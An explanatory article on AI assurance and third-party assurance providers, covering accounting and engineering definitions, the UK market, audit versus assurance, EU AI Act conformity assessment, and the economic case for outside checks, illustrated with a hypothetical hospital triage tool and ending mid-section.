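# AI assurance and the role of third-party assurance providers

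## What AI assurance is and who provides it

AI assurance means gathering evidence about an AI system or the organisation behind it, judging that evidence against stated criteria, and reporting a conclusion that other people can rely on. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, where outside accountants check a company's figures for investors who cannot inspect the books themselves. Safety engineers and cyber security specialists also use it. AI assurance is a young field. Its suppliers range from large accountancy and testing firms to small non-profit research groups, and they disagree about many things, including what to call the work.

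Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI triage tool that ranks everyone who arrives in the emergency department by urgency, based on their symptoms, vital signs and medical history. The company selling it advertises that it catches 95% of patients who need immediate care, but the hospital cannot see how the company got that number. The test patients may have been younger than the hospital's own, or may have come from the same hospitals that supplied the training data. The company may also have tried six versions and advertised the best result. The hospital can ask about this, but it would have to rely on the company's own answers.

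Several parties have a stake in this purchase. The company is the developer and knows the most about the tool. The hospital is the deployer, so it will use the tool and have to answer for the results. The patients are the affected people, and most will never learn that software decided their place in the queue. The regulator, which in Britain is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, enforces the law on medical devices.

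Any of them might want the 95% checked, and it matters who checks it. First-party checking is done by the developer, who tests its own tool. Second-party checking is done by a customer with an interest in the result, such as a hospital that runs the tool on last year's patient records before signing the contract. A third party is independent of both, such as a laboratory that neither sells the tool nor plans to use it. The developer has the best information but also the strongest reason to want a good result, while an outsider usually has less of both. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, included research with 35 members of the public. Participants cared as much about who provided the assurance as about how it was done, and they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated developer.

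### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants have described most precisely what assurance involves. ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, is their general standard for assurance work other than checking historical financial statements. Under it, the conclusion of an engagement (a single commissioned piece of work) must be "designed to enhance the degree of confidence of the intended users". An engagement has three parties. The responsible party, here the developer, answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner examines it. The intended users, here the hospital and perhaps the regulator, rely on the practitioner's report. The responsible party may be one of the intended users, but not the only one. A consultant's confidential memo telling the developer how to improve its tool may therefore be valuable, but it is not assurance under this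 standard.

The practitioner then needs a subject matter and criteria to measure it against. The subject matter might be the tool's ability to spot urgent cases, or the developer's procedures for handling patient data. ISAE 3000 requires the criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Catches 95% of urgent patients" is not usable on its own, because a tool that marked every patient as urgent would catch 100%. The criteria must also set a tolerable rate of false alarms, define "urgent" and specify which patients count.

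The practitioner must then gather sufficient and appropriate evidence. For the triage tool, the practitioner might run it on records from hospitals whose data wasn't used in training, compare its error rates across age groups, and review the developer's logs of earlier tests. The engagement ends with a written conclusion. Depending on the engagement, the practitioner either checks the developer's measurements or measures the tool directly. Direct measurement is closer to what most people mean by an AI evaluation.

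ISAE 3000 provides for two levels of confidence, both short of certainty. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce the risk of missing a serious error to an "acceptably low level", and then states the conclusion positively, for example that in their opinion the tool meets the criteria. Yearly audits of company accounts provide this level of assurance. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing has come to their attention that leads them to believe the claim is materially wrong. Reviews of half-yearly accounts usually provide limited assurance. A hospital could easily mistake the negative wording for a pass, even though the practitioner may have found nothing because they checked very little.

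A simple calculation shows the difference between the two levels of assurance. Accountants often treat the risk of a wrong conclusion as the chance that a serious error remains after the company's own checks, multiplied by the chance that the practitioner misses it. Suppose one in five claims like the developer's is seriously wrong. If the practitioner's tests miss a quarter of such errors, the overall risk is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. If lighter tests miss half of them, it is 10%. These numbers are illustrative, and ISAE 3000 leaves the acceptable risk at each level to professional judgement rather than setting a percentage. That judgement is easier in accountancy, which has a long record of past errors, than in AI, where nobody yet knows how often developers' claims are wrong.

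Safety engineers define assurance differently. The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which covers systems and software, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Engineers set out those grounds in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a large claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The claim that the triage tool is safe in this emergency department might depend on three smaller claims: that the model is accurate for patients like these, that nurses can and do overrule it, and that someone will notice if its accuracy falls. The advertised 95% relates only to the first. This definition doesn't require a practitioner or intended users, so a developer working alone could produce assurance in the engineers' sense. For aircraft and railway signals, much of the argument does come from the manufacturer.

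The third and broadest definition comes from the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). It describes assurance as the process of "measuring, evaluating and communicating" something about a system, process, product or organisation, which for AI is trustworthiness. Measuring means collecting data on how the system works and performs. Evaluating means assessing its risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in a standard. Communicating can mean producing a report, a dashboard or, in time, a certificate. The guidance sets one strict condition, that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", which is close to what the accountants require of criteria. The government has not applied this condition when counting the industry, as the market figures below show.

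All three definitions can apply at any stage of the AI lifecycle: deciding what the system is for, collecting and preparing data, building and training the model, testing it, deploying it, and monitoring and updating it until it is retired. A result that is sound at one stage may no longer hold at the next. Even if the triage tool did catch 95% of urgent cases in the developer's tests, it may do worse after the hospital changes how nurses record symptoms. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes assurance as something to repeat throughout the lifecycle. Its definition, taken from earlier work by Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald, also covers whether a system suits the particular setting and the values of the organisation using it, which assessors could not judge for the triage tool without visiting the hospital.

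Testing, certification and accreditation are also common terms. Testing means finding out how the triage tool behaves, for example by running it on a thousand old cases whose outcomes the hospital already knows. Certification is a third party's written statement that the tool, or the developer's way of managing it, meets specified requirements. Accreditation is a recognised body's confirmation that a certifier is competent and impartial. In the UK that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and the hospital can check whether UKAS has accredited the certifier before trusting a certificate.

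### How the term entered AI policy

The idea of AI assurance reached British policy in 2021 through the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body. CDEI's blog post *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) divides existing methods into two groups. Compliance assurance compares a system with a fixed standard, and includes certification, accreditation and the kind of audit accountants do. Risk assurance is a more open-ended examination of how a system works and what harm it might do. It includes impact assessments and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

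The CDEI considered independent third parties essential for compliance assurance and optional for risk assurance, where an outsider may bring expertise but the judgement belongs to whoever runs the organisation. The hospital would want both. An outside body could confirm that the tool meets a standard for medical software, and the hospital's own clinicians could ask what happens at night when the department is full and nobody has time to question the ranking. The CDEI included risk assurance even though it fits the accountants' definition badly, since it may start without agreed criteria and end without a report to anyone outside. It warned that people were using the word "audit" loosely for both kinds of assurance, and the dispute over the term continues. It also saw that compliance assurance had little to check systems against, because nobody had agreed on the standards AI systems should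 meet or on what an AI audit should cover.

The CDEI later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit inside DSIT, and the department took over the programme. DSIT published the introductory guidance in February 2024 and the market study that November. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published that September, set out plans for a profession of AI assurance. A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, followed in June 2026 to begin building that profession.

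The vocabulary is less settled outside the UK. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "AI risk management", and British financial firms told DSIT's researchers they also preferred that term. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% had heard of risk assessments and 94% of compliance audits, but only 62% had heard of bias audits and 35% of red teaming. Many organisations probably do some AI assurance without using the term.

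### The providers and the size of the UK market

Several kinds of organisation provide AI assurance. Accountancy and other professional services firms sell it alongside their existing work. Testing and standards bodies with a background in engineering also offer it. The British Standards Institution examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets, and police forces asked the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias. Specialist companies provide only AI assurance. *How assurance helps to support AI adoption*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes how Unilever uses one such specialist, Holistic AI, to assess impartially whether the AI tools it deploys are effective and fair. Unilever turns the assessments into a traffic-light ranking for its staff.

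According to DSIT, a study by the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators with an interest in digital services, found that larger assurance providers tended to offer checks across the full lifecycle with tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tended to offer lighter reviews of governance. Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 people in government and industry and found that intelligence agencies with strong technical staff kept assurance mostly in-house, while defence and police bodies without such staff relied on outside providers. Most hospitals are surely in the same position as those defence and police bodies.

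Non-profit evaluators such as METR, a research group in California, and the UK's state-run AI Security Institute concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Institute tests models before release, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make a company hand one over. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists ten gaps in UK policy, including the lack of this power and of independent verification of safety claims. Because METR and the Institute focus on frontier AI, they would be of little use to a hospital choosing a triage tool.

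The UK has measured its commercial market more closely than most countries. In *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated that AI assurance contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the cost of what they buy in) to the economy in 2024. DSIT's study, which drew on the same analysis, counted 524 firms with 12,572 employees. The government has since given these figures as "over 524" companies and 12,500 jobs.

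Much of this is not independent checking. The 524 divide as follows:

| Kind of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 |
| Diversified firms, such as professional services companies | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| Organisations that adopt AI and assure it in-house | 33 |

Developers are the largest group, and DSIT thinks their closeness to the technology may explain why. One of the two main kinds of product in the count is consulting, training and help with procedures, much of which would count as advice under ISAE 3000. The government describes third-party firms as a relatively small portion of the market but gives no percentage. The specialised companies are 16% of the firms and produce about £360 million of the £1.01 billion. Including the diversified firms would bring outside providers to just over half of all firms but would add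 few staff, because specialised companies and developers employ 96% of the workforce, leaving about 500 people across all the diversified firms and in-house adopters. DSIT counted only commercial services, so the figures exclude non-profits.

The government's 2025 roadmap also gives a smaller number, 161 "UK-based assurance firms". It attributes this figure to the November 2024 study, but the main text of that study gives 524 and does not mention 161. DSIT does not explain the difference in either publication. The wording suggests that 161 covers firms based in Britain and 524 covers all firms selling there, including foreign companies. This is a guess, and no combination of the four groups in the table adds up to 161. The roadmap uses both numbers, so 161 is not a later count showing a shrinking market.

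The growth figures need similar care. DSIT counted 84 specialised companies in 2024, while a 2023 government study had found 17. Frontier Economics projected that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years. The government's later figure of £18.8 billion also depends on the barriers to adopting AI coming down. No newer count of companies seems to have replaced DSIT's, which the trade association techUK was still quoting in June 2026 in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. By comparison, the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) reports 2,603 firms in cyber security, which ministers present as the model of a mature assurance market.

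## How assurance differs from audit and from regulatory enforcement

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) distinguishes assurance from audit in three ways. An audit covers only the outcomes of an AI system, while assurance also covers the process that produced them. Audits mostly take place after deployment, while assurance continues throughout the system's lifecycle. Audits are also more punitive, because auditors look for faults and broken rules, while assurance providers work with the people around the system to reduce its risks.

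For the hospital's triage tool, an auditor in this sense might arrive after a year of use, count the urgent patients the tool had missed and report whether it broke the law on medical devices. An assurance provider would have started before anyone wrote any code, by asking whether emergency nurses wanted a ranking at all. Kim and colleagues tried out their method on a company's tool for tagging business documents and found that the company had not properly consulted the staff it was meant to help. Those staff responded badly to the tool in testing, and the company never deployed it. By the time anyone could have checked the finished model's accuracy, the company had already spent the money to build it.

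The distinction is partly a choice of words, as the authors acknowledge. They call audits a major element of assurance, but they prefer the word "assurance" because it suggests something proactive and possibly voluntary, while "audit" suggests an inspection triggered by outside scrutiny or a failure.

### What accountants and AI researchers mean by "audit"

Kim and colleagues take their distinction from a description of accountancy in which an audit reviews a company's statements and records, while assurance examines the processes behind those records, for instance by gathering employees' views and looking at quality controls. The accountants' own standards don't divide the work this way. The full title of the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the general standard described in the previous section, refers to "Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information".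 This wording implies that an audit of past accounts is itself an assurance engagement. ICAEW also lists audits of financial statements first among the engagements that the accountants' framework covers.

The framework gives little support to the three contrasts either. An assurance engagement can examine an outcome, such as a set of accounts or a company's greenhouse gas figures, or a process, such as its internal controls. Auditors of accounts can hardly ignore process, since a company's records are better evidence when its controls work. As for timing, a conclusion about a process covers only the period the practitioner examined, so a finding that the triage developer handled patient data properly in March would provide no assurance about April.

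The contrast between punitive and constructive work is the least consistent with how accountancy uses these terms. The IAASB excludes consulting from assurance, and describes it as developing recommendations and sometimes helping to carry them out. A practitioner who reports on consulting work should avoid using the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" inappropriately, in case readers mistake the report for an independent conclusion. A firm may give both advice and assurance within one larger job, but the advice does not count as assurance. Accountancy does support Kim and colleagues' passing remark that an audit is one element of assurance.

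Like accountants, AI researchers don't observe the boundary between audit and assurance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues use "audit" for evaluations throughout the lifecycle, including a developer's evaluations of itself. Abeba Birhane and colleagues describe "ecosystem audits", which cover how an organisation designs, builds and deploys its systems. They also argue that audits have rarely held anyone to account, partly because auditors concentrate on a model's outputs and neglect the organisation around it. Jakob Mökander separates process audits, which examine a developer's governance and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system can do, and he thinks an effective audit has to link them. Kim and colleagues call that combination assurance and keep the word "audit" for the technology-oriented kind. The disagreement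 among these researchers is therefore mainly about terminology, since they agree on much of what assessors should do.

The contrast in timing has some independent support. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found that audits usually take place once a system is in use, while impact and risk assessments tend to come earlier. But its list of audits includes checks on whether a development team completed the required steps, so it doesn't support the idea that audits cover only outcomes. It also treats an audit as external scrutiny, which would exclude the internal audits that Raji and colleagues describe.

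British regulators draw the boundary differently. *AI Assurance* (2025), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), defines an audit as an assessment of whether a firm complies with laws, industry standards or its own policies. Assurance, which the DRCF defines as the UK government does, is wider and includes some kinds of audit. On this view, whether an assessment is an audit depends on what the assessor compares the system with, regardless of the assessor's timing or attitude. Firms selling these services that spoke to the regulators for the DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) said nobody agreed on which services counted as assurance, and they struggled to separate it from auditing tied to a particular legal requirement. The regulators themselves describe the most thorough service on sale, a check of every stage of development, as a "lifecycle approach" to an audit, although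 it is almost exactly what Kim and colleagues mean by assurance.

Kim and colleagues' trials also fell short of their definition. When they tested their method, the company had already retired the document tool, and the other system, which helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, was in testing. The team interviewed the people involved but did not collect data on how either system performed. By their own contrasts, the trials were neither an audit nor full assurance, because they examined only process and were largely retrospective. They present the trials as exploratory, and outside assessors often can't get performance data. Still, a buyer who sees "assurance" on a report can't infer from the word that anyone examined outcomes or that the assessment began early. The accountants' usage is the safest guide, because it treats an audit as one kind of assurance and the timing, scope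 and tone of each engagement as things to check.

### Rules that constrain and rules that penalise

The more important comparison is with regulation, which people who promote assurance often describe as restricting conduct in advance or punishing it afterwards. Rules that restrict conduct, such as bans, licences and product design duties, set out what a developer may not do or must do first. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the EU has banned the sale of AI systems made to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Rules that punish conduct set the consequences of a breach, such as a fine, an order to change the product or a court award to someone the product injured. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, can fine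 a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

Most legal regimes need both rules and penalties, since compliance with a ban is effectively voluntary if there is no penalty, and a penalty can apply only when someone breaks a rule. Comparing both with assurance shows how it differs from them.

| Question | Rules that constrain | Rules that penalise | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it? | Lawmakers or a regulator | A regulator, a prosecutor or an injured person | Usually the developer or a customer, sometimes a regulator or the law |
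| When? | Before the conduct | After a suspected breach | At any stage |
| Against which criteria? | The law | The law | The law, a standard, a contract or the developer's own claims |
| What comes out? | A duty, a permission or a refusal | An order, a fine or damages | A written conclusion |
| What follows a bad finding? | The developer may not sell, or must redesign | The developer must pay or change something | Nothing, unless the developer, a customer or the law acts on it |

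The firmest difference between assurance and regulation is what follows a bad finding. An assurance provider has no power over the developer, so the triage tool stays on sale, whatever the report contains, until someone else acts. The provider can give an unfavourable conclusion or, if it can't get enough evidence, decline to give one or withdraw. The IAASB's framework bars it from moving from reasonable to limited assurance, the weaker level, merely because it couldn't obtain the evidence for the stronger one. Timing doesn't separate assurance from regulation, because a licence or a ban comes at least as early as any assessor does. The criteria don't separate them either, since the framework lists law and regulation among the possible criteria for assurance. It also notes that regulators sometimes require a company to commission an assurance engagement.

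### A private review that goes badly

Suppose the triage developer voluntarily hires a laboratory to review its tool before launch. The laboratory finds that the tool catches 88% of urgent patients, not 95%, and explains how to retrain the model. The developer can follow this advice or ignore the report. It can also hire a second laboratory and show hospitals only the better result.

Only the developer reads the laboratory's report, as with the confidential memo in the first section, so accountants would hesitate to call it assurance. The IAASB allows a practitioner to apply assurance principles anyway, as long as the report states that its use is restricted to the developer. That statement makes the report's limits clear, but it doesn't help the hospital, which may not know that the report exists. The Ada Lovelace Institute found no consistent practice among voluntary private-sector assessments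 on publishing the findings, or even on disclosing that an assessment had taken place.

This is assurance at its most proactive, voluntary, constructive and non-binding, but it gives almost nothing to the people who most need to rely on the tool. It may still do good, because a developer with honest managers will fix the tool. If the tool later harms someone and a court or regulator obtains the private report, it would show that the developer knew what the laboratory had found. That prospect gives a developer a reason to fix the problems, but also a reason not to commission a laboratory at all.

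### Certificates before sale under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a check of this kind, called a conformity assessment, before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must formally demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, a notified body must carry out the assessment. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products, and such bodies already assess medical devices.

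The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, hiring and law enforcement. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the routes and postponed the dates.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
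|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, where the developer has fully applied the relevant standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, where standards are missing, restricted or not fully applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| All other uses on the Annex III list | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires | 2 August 2028 |

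According to the European Commission's *Article 43* summary, a developer of biometric systems can choose its conformity assessment route only if it has properly applied harmonised standards or "common specifications". Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write to match the law, and common specifications can stand in for them. Biometric systems here are those that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical traits, or are intended to recognise emotions. The developer normally picks its own notified body. But in the text of the Act on the website of the law firm activeMind.legal, a public market surveillance authority takes over that role if police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use the system.

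For every other use on the list, the procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", according to the Act's text on Springlex. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must therefore carry out the assessment itself, and no third party takes part before sale. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps: the developer verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that its design and development process is consistent with that documentation.

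Products are assessed under their own safety laws, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. The 2026 amendments keep that option for products containing AI, provided the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Adding an AI safety component to a product therefore does not by itself require third-party assessment. The amendments also moved machinery out of this group. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

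If the triage developer sold its tool to a hospital in France, the tool would fall under both halves of the scheme. Emergency triage is on the Annex III list, and a system that is high-risk only because it is on that list needs only self-assessment. But the tool is probably also a medical device. Under the amended Act, a system that is both must follow the product route, which usually requires assessment by a notified body if the software informs treatment decisions. A similar tool for ranking emergency phone calls might fall outside medical device law, in which case its developer could do the assessment itself. Whether a tool needs outside assessment therefore depends more on which older laws cover it than on how much harm a wrong ranking could do.

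None of this has started, because the EU postponed the requirements for the listed uses, which were to apply from August 2026, when the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. As of December 2026, no developer needs a certificate under the AI Act, so nobody can yet tell how well notified bodies will judge AI. Bodies that already work under the product laws may assess AI in the meantime if their existing approval covered certain requirements, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A type of system on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, although developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

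Once the rules apply, a notified body's verdict will carry more weight than any ordinary assurance report, because a developer that needs a certificate and fails to get it can't lawfully sell. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the developer's quality management system and technical documentation, then monitors the quality system. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* summary, certificates last up to five years for products and up to four for listed uses. The notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the developer doesn't correct it, though the developer can appeal. The notified body must also report refusals and withdrawals to the authority that oversees it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*.

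This is still assurance by the definition in the first section, since customers and regulators rely on the notified body's conclusion. The CDEI treated it as assurance in its blog post *The European Commission’s Artificial Intelligence Act highlights the need…* (2021), written when the Commission published its original proposal. It thought self-assessment was closer to risk assurance, which is open-ended, than to checking compliance with a fixed standard, because developers would have to judge, for example, whether their data was "sufficiently representative". It also warned that vague requirements combined with heavy fines could burden small firms. The standards' late arrival suggests it was right to worry about vagueness.

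### Audits that the law requires every year

The nearest AI equivalent to the compulsory annual audit of company accounts is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. When one of these services contains an AI system, the EU now starts its assessment of that system with the service's risk assessment, its measures against those risks and its audit. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act.

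These audits fit neither category in the Carnegie Mellon contrast. They are compulsory and happen after deployment, like an "audit" in that scheme. But they also recur, they cover how a platform manages risk as well as what its algorithms do, and an auditor who finds fault has to recommend improvements. The platform must then adopt the recommendations or explain in writing why it has not. The auditor can't force a change, but a regulator can use the audit report and the platform's response to see what to investigate.

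An assessment can be compulsory as well as early and constructive. Canada requires its public bodies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, which the Ada Lovelace Institute describes as an online questionnaire with 48 questions about risk and 33 about reducing it. The project team fills it in without a third party, and the government publishes results on its open data portal.

### Regulators who use assurance as evidence

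Britain has no general AI law that requires a certificate, and assurance is used in the legal system mostly as evidence. The DRCF has set out how this works for its four member regulators. Each can investigate firms' use of AI under existing law, and each has a different use for an outside assessor's work.

Ofcom regulates communications and enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to assess the risk of illegal content, including the risk that their own algorithms spread it. Ofcom's guidance recommends that services consider the results of external assessments, which it counts among "enhanced inputs". A video service that uses AI to estimate users' ages could commission a laboratory to test the AI, then use the results in its risk assessment. The government's cyber security framework calls for operators of essential digital infrastructure to understand automated decisions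 and be able to reproduce them, and assurance providers might help with this too.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, goes furthest in using external audits. It looks for evidence of external audit or accreditation during its own audits, and in some investigations it has asked developers or their customers to commission an independent audit. It thinks outside assessors could help test a model's statistical accuracy, check for discrimination and trace whether a system really deletes personal data. The ICO has also audited, with their consent, organisations that develop or supply AI for recruitment, and found considerable room for improvement in how they complied with data protection law and managed risks from AI.

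The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) accepts that firms may use assurance to support their compliance, but they remain responsible for it. A bank that wrongly refused loans could not defend itself to the FCA by citing a favourable report on its credit model. The CMA relies on outside assurance least. It can demand a firm's data and code and have its own specialists examine them. But under consumer law, firms are expected to take appropriate steps to prevent harm to consumers' economic interests, and a good assurance report might help a firm show that it did.

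In all these cases, the regulator treats the report as evidence and still makes the decision. This makes assurance more useful than if the report were simply filed away, but also less clearly voluntary. Few firms will feel free to refuse when the ICO asks for an audit during an investigation.

### Four properties that come apart

The cases above combine the traits "proactive", "voluntary", "constructive" and "non-binding" in different ways, but advocates of assurance tend to present the four together, as if one implied the others.

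| Case | Before deployment? | Voluntary? | Helps the developer improve? | Free to ignore a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private review of the triage tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the law |
| EU certificate from a notified body | Yes | No | Partly, through required corrections | No |
| Annual audit of a large platform | No | No | Yes | No, the platform must respond |
| ICO audit by consent | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the ICO can still investigate |

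Early assurance can be mandatory, as with an EU certificate that the law will require before sale. Assurance can also be constructive without leaving the developer free to ignore the result. The platform auditor, for example, recommends improvements, and the platform has to respond. The strongest conflict is between helping the developer and judging it. EU law bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their independence, for much the same reason that accountants keep advice separate from assurance.

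Anyone who claims that assurance is better than regulation therefore needs to say which property of assurance makes it better. If the benefit comes from finding problems early, a compulsory early check provides it too. If it comes from candour between developer and assessor, privacy and the absence of penalties matter a great deal, and adding legal force may destroy part of the benefit.

### How assurance and enforcement fit together

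The best-known theory of how regulators combine persuasion and punishment comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator uses persuasion, and most cases end there. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones, and at the top suspends or revokes the firm's licence. The regulator moves back down the pyramid when the firm starts to cooperate.

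They argue that a regulator should begin gently, because punishing a firm that was willing to comply wastes money and breeds resentment. But firms that see no reason to comply will exploit a regulator that can only be gentle. A regulator whose only sanction is closing a company down is not much better off, because firms know it won't do that over a small breach. A regulator with many steps can make a believable threat at each one, and persuasion works at the first steps because severe sanctions are available later.

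Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation". A company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and an independent compliance group inside the company monitors them. If managers overrule that group, its director has to tell the agency. This arrangement uses the company's detailed knowledge of its own business without letting it hide a bad finding. Assurance fits near the base of this scheme, where it gives a regulator the information to judge whether persuasion is working, but it can't replace the upper levels.

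The EU's 2026 amendments give the AI Office a similar set of escalating powers over the systems it supervises, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large platforms. The AI Office can request information, which a company may decline to provide, or issue a formal demand that the company must answer. It can hold a "structured dialogue" and make a company's promises legally binding. It can also inspect premises, impose fines, and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. It may appoint independent auditors to help it, in which case the outside assessors work for the enforcer.

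A rough calculation shows why assurance and enforcement depend on each other. Suppose the triage developer's private review has found the 88% figure, and fixing the tool would cost £300,000. The fine for selling it with a false claim is £4 million, and a regulator working alone has a 5% chance of finding out. The expected fine is 0.05 × £4 million, or £200,000, so ignoring the problem is cheaper than fixing it. If the laboratory's report had to go to the regulator, and that raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected fine would be £2 million and the developer would fix the tool. But if the regulator had no power to fine, the expected penalty would be zero however good the report was. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out reputation, lawsuits and conscience, any of which might be enough to make the developer fix the tool.

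British assurance providers made a similar argument to the DRCF. Many said that assurance can become a box-ticking exercise when standards aren't backed by enforceable rules, and that laws are hard to enforce without standards to measure against. Consistent with this, they were concentrating on foreign legislation such as the EU AI Act, and said they needed to do more work before they could offer services for Britain's online safety and digital markets regimes. Because these firms gain customers when governments tighten the rules, their behaviour is better evidence than their opinion. Many also said that reputation was the main reason customers came to them, though regulation was becoming more important, so some demand evidently exists without a legal threat.

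Demand for thorough, independent assessment is less certain. One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues, a lawyer at a large carmaker, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Kim and colleagues worry that companies will use assessments for show, and suggest regular publication of reports as a remedy. However, developers will be more guarded with an assessor whose findings may reach the public or a regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that drawback for the most important findings, those that managers have decided to ignore. The EU has accepted it only in part. A notified body must report a refusal to the authorities, but a developer who fails its own assessment under the internal procedure has no matching duty to tell anyone.

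## The argument for providing assurance before anyone requires it

Most AI systems can still go on sale without a check by anyone outside the developer. Supporters of assurance think developers should arrange outside checks anyway, and that many will find them worth the money. Their argument has five premises:

1. Buyers and the public can't observe how safe an AI system is.
2. A credible outside check lets the developers of safe systems prove that they are safe.
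3. Faults cost less to fix when someone finds them early.
4. Law arrives late, and people need protection in the meantime.
5. Customers, investors and insurers will reward developers whose systems pass.

The argument depends most on the promised rewards, because a developer that expects none has little reason to pay for a check it might fail. But the evidence for those rewards is weaker than the evidence for the rest of the argument.

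### What buyers can't see

The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars. A car's owner knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car) but a buyer doesn't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who stop selling. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market. Economists call this adverse selection.

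Suppose a safe AI system is worth 100 to a buyer and an unsafe one 20, and half of those on sale are safe. Buyers who can't tell which are safe will pay at most 60, the average. If a safe system costs 70 to build and an unsafe one costs 10, developers of safe systems lose money and leave. Once buyers realise that only unsafe systems remain, they pay 20. Buyers would have paid 80 for a safe system, but no developer could convince them that its system was safe.

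*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside assessment of the leading AI companies, describes the same danger in their market. Careful developers pay for safety work, while less careful ones can make similar claims while spending less.

Buyers have some information, such as published test scores, but bad systems can also score well. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulated a lemons market in a user study. Some of its low-quality systems matched the good ones on measurable accuracy but were worse in other ways, so their sellers had good reason to publish their accuracy scores. Even a simple badge could reduce harmful adoption if it reliably flagged the inaccurate systems.

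Akerlof's model fits AI imperfectly. Large buyers can often test a system themselves, as the hospital could by running the triage tool on last year's patients, so the problem is worse for small buyers and the public. A car's owner also knows its faults, whereas an AI developer may sincerely believe a claim that is wrong. Even an honest developer can't prove something it doesn't know, so in that case the assessor is useful mainly for finding out whether the claim is true.

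### How strict the check has to be

Another economist, Michael Spence, explained in 1973 how good sellers can solve this problem. They need a signal that costs them less, relative to what they gain, than it would cost a bad seller. An outside check can be such a signal, because the developer of a safe system is more likely to pass and so can expect to gain more for the same fee.

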